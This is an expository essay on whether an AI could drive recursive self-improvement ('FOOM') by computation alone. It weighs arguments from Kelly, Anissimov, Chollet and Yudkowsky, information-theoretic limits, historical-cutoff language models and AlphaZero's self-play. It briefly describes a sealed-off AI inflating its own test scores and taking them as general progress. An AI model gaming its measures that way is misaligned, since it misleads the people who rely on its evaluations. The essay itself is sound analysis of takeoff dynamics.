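# Can an AI Improve Itself by Internal Simulation Alone? The Argument and the Limits It Sets on FOOM

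## What the argument says and where it came from

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then does the same work better. Some researchers expect such a loop to take AI from about human level to far beyond it within days, weeks or months, a scenario they call FOOM. One objection is that however fast an AI computes, it has to wait for a cell culture to grow or a metal part to wear out if it needs to know the outcome. The question is how far a system could improve itself by computing alone, and how often it would have to stop and wait for physical results.

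The word "FOOM" comes from a debate on blogs in late 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Some writers use the word more strictly. In the forum post *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an engineer who thinks the scenario possible but unlikely uses it to mean that an AI goes from the ability of one human to that of a whole civilization in only days or hours.

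The idea is older than the term "FOOM". In a passage that later writers date to 1965, the statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. A machine can design at its own speed, but it may not be able to find out at that speed whether the design works, a step the passage leaves out.

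In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out the iteration that Good left implicit, in which a first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building AIs than the one before. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, whether humans do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains fizzle out or explode. Yudkowsky's older notion of a "seed AI" is narrower. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts it, the improvement has to expand the system's capacity to improve, not just raise its scores at some task. Neither usage requires a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the loop as an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, and warns against taking AI's present help with research as proof of a sustained, mostly autonomous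 loop.

"Internal simulation" means reaching an answer by computation alone, whether by reasoning, calculating, running a model of a physical system, or practising against oneself. A simulated answer is one that nobody has yet checked against the thing it is about. Real-world input means new observations, measurements or results of actions from outside the computer. Data already in storage do not count.

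### The argument

1. A self-improvement loop runs at computer speed only if the system both finds and checks each improvement inside the computer.
2. Steps that need the world run at the world's speed.
3. So fast self-improvement reaches only as far as simulated answers are reliable.

The first premise has two halves, and the argument rests mainly on the one about checking. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) observe in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that generative models have made proposals very easy to produce, so the difficulty is now deciding which ones to keep. If one family of models writes the proposal, sets the target and marks the result, a rising score may mean only that the models' outputs have become more consistent with each other. Zenil and colleagues therefore sort self-improvement loops by where the marking comes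 from. In a closed loop, the successor trains to match its predecessor's output. In an externally evaluated loop, the model may still generate nearly everything, but a set of rules, a benchmark or a verifier (a procedure that tests whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker) determines which proposals are kept. In a "mechanism-seeking" loop, the system builds an explicit hypothesis, such as a program or a causal model, derives consequences that it could not simply replay from its training data, and tests them.

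"External" here means independent of the model's own opinion. An external check can still run on the same machine as the model, as a check against the rules of chess does. The first premise therefore requires a check that is both fast and independent. Games and formal proofs have one. A drug trial is too slow, and a model's confidence in its own answer isn't independent. Whether humans are involved doesn't matter. Zenil and colleagues point out that an autonomous scientific agent could read instruments and run experiments all day with little human help. The agent would get independent results, but it would have to wait for the experiments to finish.

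The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It interprets the theory as showing that a system can refine itself within bounds without new outside resources, but that open-ended improvement needs a continuing supply of data or computing power, continuing contact with an environment, or an ingredient that current architectures lack.

The second premise is a special case of a familiar point in economics, that adding more of one input helps little when another is in short supply. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence". A laboratory waiting for its mice to age may gain little from cleverer scientists, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots.

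The conclusion also depends on how many slow steps there are and how long each one takes, which the three lines do not state. Suppose a loop needs *n* tests in the world, each taking time *t*, and they must run one after another because the choice of each test depends on the previous result. Then the loop takes at least *n* × *t*, however fast the thinking in between. With thirty tests, that minimum is a month if each test takes a day, which still counts as FOOM, and thirty years if each takes a year. Much of the dispute is about these two numbers, though the people in it seldom give figures for them.

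*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that the supply of chips would also limit self-improvement, even for an AI that needed no laboratory experiments, because each round requires a new training run. The post, written when GPT-4 was among the largest models, put the world's stock of high-end AI chips at under a million, which together could perform about 10<sup>26</sup> operations a day. If a human-level system needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and the next level needs ten times as many, training that next level would occupy every such chip on Earth for ten days. If training took a hundredth as many operations, perhaps three levels would fit into a week. The chip count is out of date, but the speed of self-improvement would still depend on how much computation each training run needs.

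Both camps mostly accept the first premise. Defenders of FOOM dispute the second premise and the conclusion. They argue that an AI could speed up the work that has to be done in the physical world, that it would need much less of that work than human scientists do, or that computed answers stay reliable across a very wide range of problems. Most sceptics accept both premises and argue that computed answers stop being reliable early on.

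### Kelly and Anissimov on "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the sceptical case in late 2008 in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was criticising a scenario in which an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, solves protein folding in a few hours, orders custom proteins from online laboratories by email, and two days later has a working nanodevice that can build better ones. Kelly answered that no intelligence could learn how the body ages just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, or get from the records of past fission experiments to a working fusion reactor in a day. The data needed to answer such questions do not exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years to produce them.

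The scenario he attacked does include a step in the physical world, the two-day delivery, but in it the first batch of proteins works and no second order is needed.

Kelly also saw the obvious way round his objection, which is to simulate the cell and run the simulation fast. He accepted that people will do this someday, but argued that the "testing, vetting and proving" of the simulation must happen in calendar time, at the pace of the thing it imitates. This is the best point in the essay, though it holds less generally than he thought. Researchers can check a model of ageing against the records of patients whom doctors have already followed for decades, without any new waiting, but they can't do the same for a treatment that nobody has tried.

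Michael Anissimov replied in *Think Twice* (2013) by separating the question of how hard it is to reach a given conclusion from given data from the question of whether anyone can run experiments faster than humans are used to. On the first, he listed inventions whose ingredients had been available for centuries. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes good enough to find cells came much later. These cases suggest that people often fail to draw conclusions they could have reached. They are weaker evidence that the ancients could have skipped the trials, since a balloon-maker with the right idea still has to find a fabric that holds hot air.

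Another of his examples is a 6-by-7-pixel portrait of Napoleon, about 168 bits of information, which half the people in one study recognised. They had seen pictures of Napoleon before, so they could use the 168 bits to pick out his face from a large store of earlier experience. We can therefore learn something from this example about a system with a lot of relevant stored knowledge, but very little about one that faces an unfamiliar cell.

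On the second question, Anissimov named four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, make it smaller and more efficient, run many in parallel, and choose better ones to begin with. He described a robotic system that carries out 1,536 chemical tests at once with 23 nanolitres of each compound, and imagined warehouses full of such machines. Parallel testing answers Kelly where the tests are independent. It helps less when each test depends on the result of the last, because then only faster tests or a shorter chain will save time. Anissimov thought the chain could shrink a great deal, and that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand, but he gave no example to establish that ratio. His historical example of fast science was the Second World War. By his own rough estimate, innovation then ran at three to four times its pre-war rate, which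 is impressive but far short of FOOM.

Near the end, Anissimov conceded that physical experiments are needed to verify models. Once an AI has verified some part of a model, he argued, it can run that part millions of times faster than the real world, much as engineers now calculate a bridge instead of building trial bridges. Both men therefore agree that simulations must be tested, but Kelly thinks each new problem requires new tests, while Anissimov sees testing as closer to a one-time task. The bridge example supports Anissimov's view because the same mechanics applies to the next bridge, but neither man showed whether the same is true of cells.

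### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, raised a more fundamental objection than Kelly's in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He wrote that intelligence can grow only through a "co-evolution of the mind, its sensorimotor modalities, and its environment", so it makes no sense to speak of improving a brain in a jar. On this view, the first premise describes something impossible, at least if it refers to improving general intelligence.

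Chollet gave a second argument in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He argued that science is a self-improving system, since it yields better instruments and computers that speed up science, yet it has not exploded. Whenever one part of the system improves, another becomes the bottleneck, and science now consumes exponentially growing resources for roughly linear progress. As evidence, he cited work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the importance of discoveries over the past century or so, and the ratings stayed flat over time. The two arguments are separable, so one can reject his definition of intelligence and still worry about bottlenecks.

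Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), MIRI being the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. He said he knew of no major technical voice in the field who claimed that problem-solving can go on independently of an environment. He accepted as a mathematical truth that a general learner needs "some amount" of experience before it can master a specific problem, but it does not follow that the amount is large, or that gathering it takes thirty years and not three days. (He has made stronger claims elsewhere about how little data a very capable mind would need.)

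The logic is sound, but Yudkowsky's reply does not show that the amount is small, just as Chollet had not shown that it is large. Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go from scratch in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything humans knew about the game. He saw no reason why a general system could not surpass the human grasp of scientific method in a similar way. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* offers one possible reason: a tiny program can predict the entire world of Go exactly, so practice inside the machine is practice at the real game.

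Yudkowsky also proposed a thought experiment in which AI researchers in a virtual world run a thousand times faster and keep their computers, but can't do any new physics or biology experiments. He expected AI development to go much faster, perhaps by a factor of 50 rather than 1,000, because the trial runs would not speed up along with the researchers. The 50 is a guess, but the set-up makes the scope of his claim precise. He was defending progress in AI software by minds with plenty of stored knowledge and no laboratory, whereas Kelly had been writing about cancer.

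### Which inputs, and for which goal

That mismatch appears throughout the literature, so it helps to sort the claims by what information the AI is allowed to receive and what it is trying to improve.

| Input available | Better AI software | Better science and technology | Effective action in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| None at all | Self-play in a game with fixed rules | Pure mathematics with a proof checker | Nothing known to act on |
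| A frozen stock of human data | Sped-up researchers with computers and no laboratory | Curing ageing from the published literature | Planning a war or a campaign from books |
| A trickle of new data | Occasional reports from users | A few well-chosen experiments | A few days' practice with a new body |
| Free experimentation | Testing new systems on real work everywhere | Warehouses of robotic laboratories | Use throughout the economy |

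Zenil and colleagues distinguish two ways a learner can be open-ended. It can compute more of what its existing data imply, or it can acquire new data. Fast hardware helps directly with the first.

The software column is unusual because the thing being improved is already on the computer. Researchers can run a real test of a new training method without leaving the building, so a person can believe in very fast progress in software and still agree with Kelly about biology. Reed (2026) takes nearly this position in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI takes over AI research completely, but denies that broad superintelligence would quickly come out of an isolated data centre. He argues that skill needs practice and that, for most work, the material to practise on does not exist. The internet holds a great deal of writing about negotiation but very few records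 of the steps themselves, so training on it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently from data does not help when there are no relevant data. Some facts, such as what buyers will prefer, do not exist until the buyers act.

Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A sealed-off AI would raise its test scores and treat the higher scores as general progress. Reed calls the claim about missing data partly a guess and the one about markets speculative. The essay is best read as a clear statement of the position, with few measurements to support it.

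Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* rejects the natural reply that better simulators would solve the problem, much as Kelly did. A program that wins at chess on a screen has won a real game, but a program that designs a good rocket in a simulated world has solved a different and probably easier problem than designing a real one. This is because the simulator's builders had to decide which details to leave out, and they needed to know how real rockets fail to decide well.

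Several of the disagreements shrink when they are placed in the grid. Kelly's claim that nobody will cure ageing by reading and Yudkowsky's claim that faster researchers would speed up AI concern different columns, so they could both be true. Anissimov, who allows experiments but wants them faster and fewer, is mostly defending a lower row than the one Kelly attacked. Yudkowsky and Reed still disagree about whether ability in one column carries over to the next. Yudkowsky expects a system that has become very good at reasoning to apply that ability to biology or markets with little new experience, while Reed expects it to start as a novice in those fields.

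## How much can be worked out from data already held

An AI that receives nothing new from the world can still study everything that people have already recorded. Kelly thought these records could not yield a cure for ageing, and Anissimov thought people had left much in them undiscovered. Both could be right. A faster or cleverer computer can answer a question that the records settle but nobody has done the calculation for, but it cannot supply a missing fact when the records would be the same whichever answer were true.

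### Missing facts and missing calculations

Information theory puts an exact limit on what processing can add. Let X be the thing someone wants to know about, Y the stored data, and Z whatever a computer produces from Y. If X can affect Z only through Y, which mathematicians write as X → Y → Z, then the data-processing inequality holds:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Here I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. In words, no processing of the data can increase the information they contain about X.

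The proof uses two ways of writing the information that Y and Z together carry about X: I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) and I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), where the bar means "once you already know". Z came from Y alone, so it adds nothing about X once you know Y, and I(X;Z|Y) is zero. I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y), however intelligent the program is.

Suppose a machine picks a ten-character password at random from capital letters, small letters and digits. There are 62<sup>10</sup> possibilities, about 8.4 × 10<sup>17</sup>, so the password holds about 59.5 bits of information. A log of the owner's unrelated chats contains none of those bits. An AI that had only the log could study it for a million years, and its best guess would still have one chance in 8.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> of being right. If the owner had chosen the password herself and often wrote about her dog, the log would contain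 some information about the password, and a clever reader could use it to make a better guess.

RSA numbers are the opposite case. Each is the product of two large primes, and RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the primes from the product. RSA-896, a public challenge number 896 bits long, was not factored until September 2026. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two prime factors, each 135 digits long, which Weis found with Anthropic's model Claude. Anyone can check them in a fraction of a second by multiplying them. The public number already determined both primes, so factoring it added no information in the sense of the inequality.

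*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that factoring RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs (chips that do many calculations in parallel) running at once. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), the work ran on idle machines. For RSA-260, a slightly smaller number, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (Root.cz, 2026) gives a total of about 4,900 GPU-days, worth some $414,000. The method was the general number field sieve, a known algorithm. AI coding agents helped adapt existing software to GPUs and tune it, so that the main stage needed about a tenth of the computation required by the best publicly known version. Better software engineering thus made it practical to compute an answer without new data or new mathematics.

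Data can also determine an answer that takes too much computation to find. Factoring a 2048-bit number of the kind that protects real traffic would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or something like a trillion GPU-years, by the usual formula for the number field sieve's running time. A much better algorithm would reduce that work, but *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that nobody had broken RSA encryption as of early December 2026.

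An AI can sometimes compute a fact it lacks from data it already holds. Websites usually store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, which is easy to compute from the password and hard to reverse. An AI that got hold of the hash could test guesses by itself, and at a billion guesses a second it would find the random ten-character password in about thirteen years on average. The password is still just as random, but the AI can search for it because the hash depends on it.

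Whether a new training method beats the old one on a stored set of test problems can also be settled by calculation. The code, the data and the random seed determine the result, though the only way to find it may be to run the training. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram calls the general obstacle computational irreducibility. Someone who has a system's exact rules may still have to apply them step by step to learn what the system will do. Calculation is only part of the problem in predicting a drug's effect on a patient. Known physics governs the molecules, but nobody has a record of the state of every cell, and even with one, the calculation may take too much computing.

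In a recent example from theoretical physics, the missing calculation looked more like research. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how Andrew Strominger and colleagues had stalled on a conjecture about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A public version of ChatGPT proposed an answer, and an in-house OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists spent a week checking the calculation by hand. The accepted theory of gluons already implied the result. Strominger thought that without help, his group might have found it the next day or never.

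A Russian news report, *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), describes a larger test. Physicists wrote 50 unpublished research-level problems, each of which would take a world-class expert most of a day, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them for under $3 each. In several cases the physicists marked an answer wrong and later found the mistake in their own solution. Cutting off internet access made little difference to the models' accuracy, which suggests that they had absorbed much of the literature in training. However, the study could not rule out that the training data had helped more directly.

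The problems tested known methods, not the ability to make a fundamentally new discovery. The one problem Astra failed, which every other model also failed, asked for a differential equation to match a given curve, and its wording was ambiguous. A single failure is weak evidence, but finding the law behind a curve is harder for anyone than computing the curve from the law, because many equations can produce nearly the same curve.

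### What a limited learner gains by computing

Taken at face value, the data-processing inequality seems to imply that nobody learns anything from a proof, or from practising chess alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this puzzle. Its main example is AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and became a large neural network that beats any human. The question is where the information in the network came from.

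The two standard measures of information mistakenly imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Shannon's measure applies to uncertain outcomes, and a deterministic calculation has none. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and a short program containing the rules of the game and the training procedure can produce AlphaZero's network. Finzi and colleagues trace the mistake to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect play from the rules of chess, so perfect play would give it no new information, but it would give a great deal to any observer with limited computing power.

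Their replacement measure takes the observer's limits into account. Imagine that a learner must describe some data in two parts: a program P that predicts them, and the corrections needed where the predictions miss. Only programs that run within a time limit T are allowed. The learner picks the program that makes the total as short as possible:

minimise |P| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/P(X)], over programs P that run within time T

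The length of the winning program, |P|, is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure this learner can extract from them. The remaining term is the data's time-bounded entropy, the part the learner can't predict. A plain colour gradient has little of either. Randomly shuffled pixels have a lot of entropy and almost no epiplexity, while photographs of animals have plenty of epiplexity. One can roughly estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data, plotting its error as it falls, and measuring the area between the curve and its final level.

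Under this definition, computation can create information. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. These rules produce stable objects, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited computing power would simulate every cell and would not need the concept of a glider. A limited observer does better to learn what the objects are and how they collide, so its model ends up with more structure than the rules contain. Computation can also make something simple look random. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits that no practical test can distinguish from true randomness.

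None of this breaks the inequality. AlphaZero's information was about chess, which the rules define completely, and computation turned it from a form the program could not use into one it could. The random password stays as safe as ever, because the chat log never contained it in any form. Finzi and colleagues also warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner absorbs, and that the structure may be irrelevant to a particular task. A sealed-off system could learn a great deal about gliders and be no better at medicine. (It could also get worse by training on its own unchecked outputs, which is a separate problem.)

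Existing records can supply at most I(X;Y) bits about the answer to a question about the world, where I(X;Y) is the mutual information between the records and the answer. How far below that limit has human science stayed?

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* suggests that people work out far less from their data than the data would allow. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and people read the pattern as a message. After a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid 512 cells wide and 256 high. Years of study leave two main theories: the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a system like the Game of Life. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and people realize that the grids are frames of a very slow film. The third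 frame forces a major revision of the physics, but the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein did not come close to using his data efficiently. A superintelligence watching through a webcam, he wrote, would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading one. He accepted that one extra bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity gives no information about it. But he thought these limits lay far above anything people had achieved. His standard of efficiency was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no real computer can carry out. It considers every computable hypothesis, gives shorter ones a higher starting probability, and revises all their probabilities as evidence arrives.

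The story supports the need for fresh data more than its moral suggests. Its scientists find a good way to test theories on data they already have, by showing bright students the first 32 rows of a grid and seeing how well the students' models predict the other 224. Yet a civilisation of geniuses could not choose between the two main theories until the second grid arrived, and then the first 128 bits were enough. Later the humans get onto the aliens' internet and read their physics papers, so they learn the new physics partly from experiments the aliens had done. They also have half a billion years to think while three days pass for the aliens. A computer with that advantage would have enormous computing power as well as intelligence.

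In another 2008 essay, *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky described how Einstein found general relativity from data he already had. Einstein knew that gravitational and inertial mass are always equal, and he thought that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell whether the room was accelerating or the rest of the universe was accelerating the other way. He used these ideas and the established laws to look for the simplest theory with the right properties, rather than fitting equations to the planets' motions. Yudkowsky reads this as ordinary induction at a higher level, because Einstein had learned from known laws what a physical law tends to look like and used that to predict the next one.

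Einstein needed more of the existing data to reach general relativity than Yudkowsky's essay allows. Yudkowsky says Einstein used the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit only to check his answer, and made no mistake that needed further evidence to correct. But in 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's orbit from an earlier version of the theory and got far too small an effect, and in 1915 Einstein listed that failure among his reasons for dropping that version. The observations of Mercury were decades old, so he was still working from stored data. Yudkowsky himself warned against drawing too much from the case, because we mostly remember the people whose armchair reasoning succeeded.

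titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replied to the falling-apple claim in a 2023 post. He granted that a superintelligence could get a lot from the first few frames. It might infer that objects exist, that they move in three dimensions, and that the apple falls with constant acceleration. After that the returns shrink quickly, because frame 21 mostly repeats what the first 20 have already established. Raw bits are not in short supply. Three ordinary webcam frames contain over 20 million of them, but almost none depend on which theory of gravity is true.

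His best example is a pair of apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. Newton's law gives the attraction between them:

F = Gm<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r² = (6.67 × 10<sup>−11</sup> × 0.1 × 0.1)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres per second squared. In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other. titotal's post gives a smaller acceleration because he left out the division by 0.1 kg, but even with the corrected figure the webcam could not detect the movement. If the picture is a metre wide and 1,920 pixels across, each pixel covers about half a millimetre, about 400,000 times the distance moved. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times the force of attraction. To measure the attraction between masses in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish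 needed a 160 kg ball, a special balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

To a viewer who has seen only the video, falling apples look like evidence against Newton, since they accelerate downwards together and don't visibly attract each other. The ground could be exerting a constant force on everything, or the camera could be on an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's account, the AI would have to suppose that an unseen object exists some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apples. Even then, it couldn't tell whether the force weakens with the square of the distance or in some other way. Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. The classic evidence was Mercury's orbit, which drifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal's figure is 38), or about a hundredth of a degree. titotal added that the apple and the grass he had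 shown his readers were computer graphics, made by programs that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

The accelerating spaceship deserves more attention than titotal gives it, because Einstein began from the same idea, that gravity and acceleration look alike from inside a closed room. A mind that already had the mathematics of curved space could use that idea to write down general relativity as one possibility, which is roughly what Yudkowsky claimed. titotal took him to be making the stronger claim that the AI would have good reason to give the theory a fairly high probability.

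The difference is easy to see in Bayes' rule. For two theories A and B and data D,

P(A|D)/P(B|D) = [P(D|A)/P(D|B)] × [P(A)/P(B)]

If both theories predict the same pixels, the first factor on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. By thinking longer, an AI can add theories to its list and work out what each one predicts, but it can't change the odds between theories that make the same predictions about all the data already recorded. An AI with the right theory somewhere on a long list would know which experiments to run, and it might need far fewer of them than human scientists did, but it would have to run them before it knew which machine to build.

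An actual AI would have more than three frames to go on. It would have the records of Mercury's orbit and the eclipse photographs, and titotal agreed that an AI with the same information as human physicists could have reached their laws much faster. His argument is strongest where the deciding observation has not yet been made, as in quantum gravity. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that physicists have had candidate theories for decades but lack an experiment to choose between them. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed another in an 83-page preprint that he wrote with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the proposal reproduces the known formula for the entropy of a black hole and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. Agreement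 with accepted physics is a serious test that most ideas fail, but the rival theories were also built to pass it, so it does little to help physicists choose between them.

### Models that have read only old books

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing how much a machine can get out of old knowledge by training a model only on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This test avoids one weakness of the falling-apple argument, because we know that a person with access to the physics of the time could make the discovery.

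Several groups have built models of this kind. Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), was trained on text written before 1931. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports that its developers measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to the model, and that they list Hassabis's question among their research aims. *GPT-1905* describes a smaller model, with 3.29 billion parameters, whose training text stops just before Einstein's papers of 1905. That text includes Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* documents a related model with a 1900 cut-off, which its developer trained further with rewards for reasoning about physics.

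There are some measurements of how well such models cope with the future. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares them by the number of bits they need to encode each byte of text, where a lower number means better prediction:

| Model | Last year of training text | Bits per byte, before cut-off | Bits per byte, after cut-off | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 | 19% |
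| GPT-1900 (base) | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 | 40% |
| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 30% |
| Talkie-1930 (base) | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 42% |

Later text is harder for every model, including the modern Llama. The figures do not separate the possible causes, since new slang and new names would raise the score just as new science would. No one in 1913 could have worked out the new names by reasoning.

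The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* treats it as an open question whether any of these models can anticipate a later discovery. A failure would not mean much at present, because the models are still weak. *GPT-1905* learned from about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Talkie's developers hope to collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, but even with that much they expect only to match GPT-3.5, a long-outdated model. A success would need careful checking, because one misdated book, or a modern preface to an old one, could reveal the answer. The rewards could also reveal it if the people who design them know which contradictions in classical physics turned out to matter.

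Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects current language models to fail at this kind of discovery, and thinks their size has little to do with it. *LLMs can't jump* (2026) separates three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case and guarantees the result, as when a computer runs code. Induction finds a rule that fits many cases. Abduction starts with something surprising and invents a cause or a new rule to explain it. Zahavy thinks Einstein got from experience to new axioms by abduction, that he did this through "embodied simulation", and that language models have no equivalent.

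Einstein's thought experiments needed no new observations, so Zahavy is describing something that present language models lack but a different kind of program might have. The models that solve nearly all of the 50 physics problems are still worse at choosing an important question, or at noticing when to change direction, than at solving problems with checkable answers. This partly fits his view, but it is a difference of degree and doesn't show that the missing step is beyond these models.

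It is also unclear how different Zahavy's "jump" is from what Yudkowsky described. Leslie, who discusses Zahavy's argument in his newsletter The Ruffian, notes that great scientists often had deep convictions that guided their search when the data could not. Kepler's belief that the Sun must be central came from Neoplatonism, and Faraday expected the forces of nature to be one because he believed that one God had made them. In Yudkowsky's terms these are starting probabilities, and a machine could have them too. But a strong conviction can be wrong. Kepler was just as sure that the five regular solids fixed the spacing of the planets, which they do not. He also began with circular orbits, and gave them up because they put Mars eight arcminutes from where Tycho Brahe had observed it years before.

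## Games, mathematics and code: where computing the answer is enough

A program can work out whether a chess move is legal and who has won by applying the rules. It doesn't need records like Tycho's, which Kepler needed to correct his theory. Mathematics is similar once mathematicians have agreed on their axioms. Much of programming is too, because running a program on an input shows what it does with that input.

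In games, mathematics and code, a computer can propose answers and check them independently of the model that proposed them, as the first premise of the argument requires. If self-improvement by computing alone can be fast anywhere, it should be fast here.

### AlphaZero

The best-known example is AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by self-play, that is, by playing against itself and learning from the results. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how it combines a neural network with a search.

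The network takes a board position and produces a list of probabilities **p**, one for each possible move, and a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates the result of the game. Its parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

Before each move, the program simulates 800 lines of play. It favours moves the network rates as probable, moves that have led to positions with a good estimated result, and moves it has not tried often. It then converts how often it tried each first move into a second list of probabilities, π. Because π accounts for what happens several moves later, it is usually a better guide than **p**.

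The program picks moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − π · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network misjudged the result, and the second is large when its first guess at the moves differed from what the search found. The third discourages extreme parameter values. A better network makes the next search more accurate, which in turn gives the network a better example to learn from. In principle, the network and the search could converge on the same bad moves. The game result, z, prevents this because a bad plan loses games however highly the network rates it. The correction is incomplete, since a mistake doesn't affect the result if neither side can exploit it.

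| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Overtook an earlier champion program after | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

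Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. In chess, each of the 5,000 chips finished a game about every four seconds on average. Each of Kelly's experiments on ageing would take months or years. The games are also independent of one another, so thousands can run at once.

AlphaZero learned to play chess from fewer than one in 10<sup>37</sup> of the game's possible positions. It trained on at most 2.9 billion positions, and *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number possible at about 10<sup>47</sup>. In its matches, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

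AlphaZero needed no human games, but its designers gave it the exact rules. It used them to predict the position after any sequence of moves, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. It therefore never had to learn how the game works, and the result of each game was never in doubt. The same method worked for all three games, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each, so AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess did not improve its shogi.

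### Language models that set their own problems

In self-play, the opponent gets stronger as the player improves. Language models have mostly practised on problems and answers that people supplied. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own problems instead.

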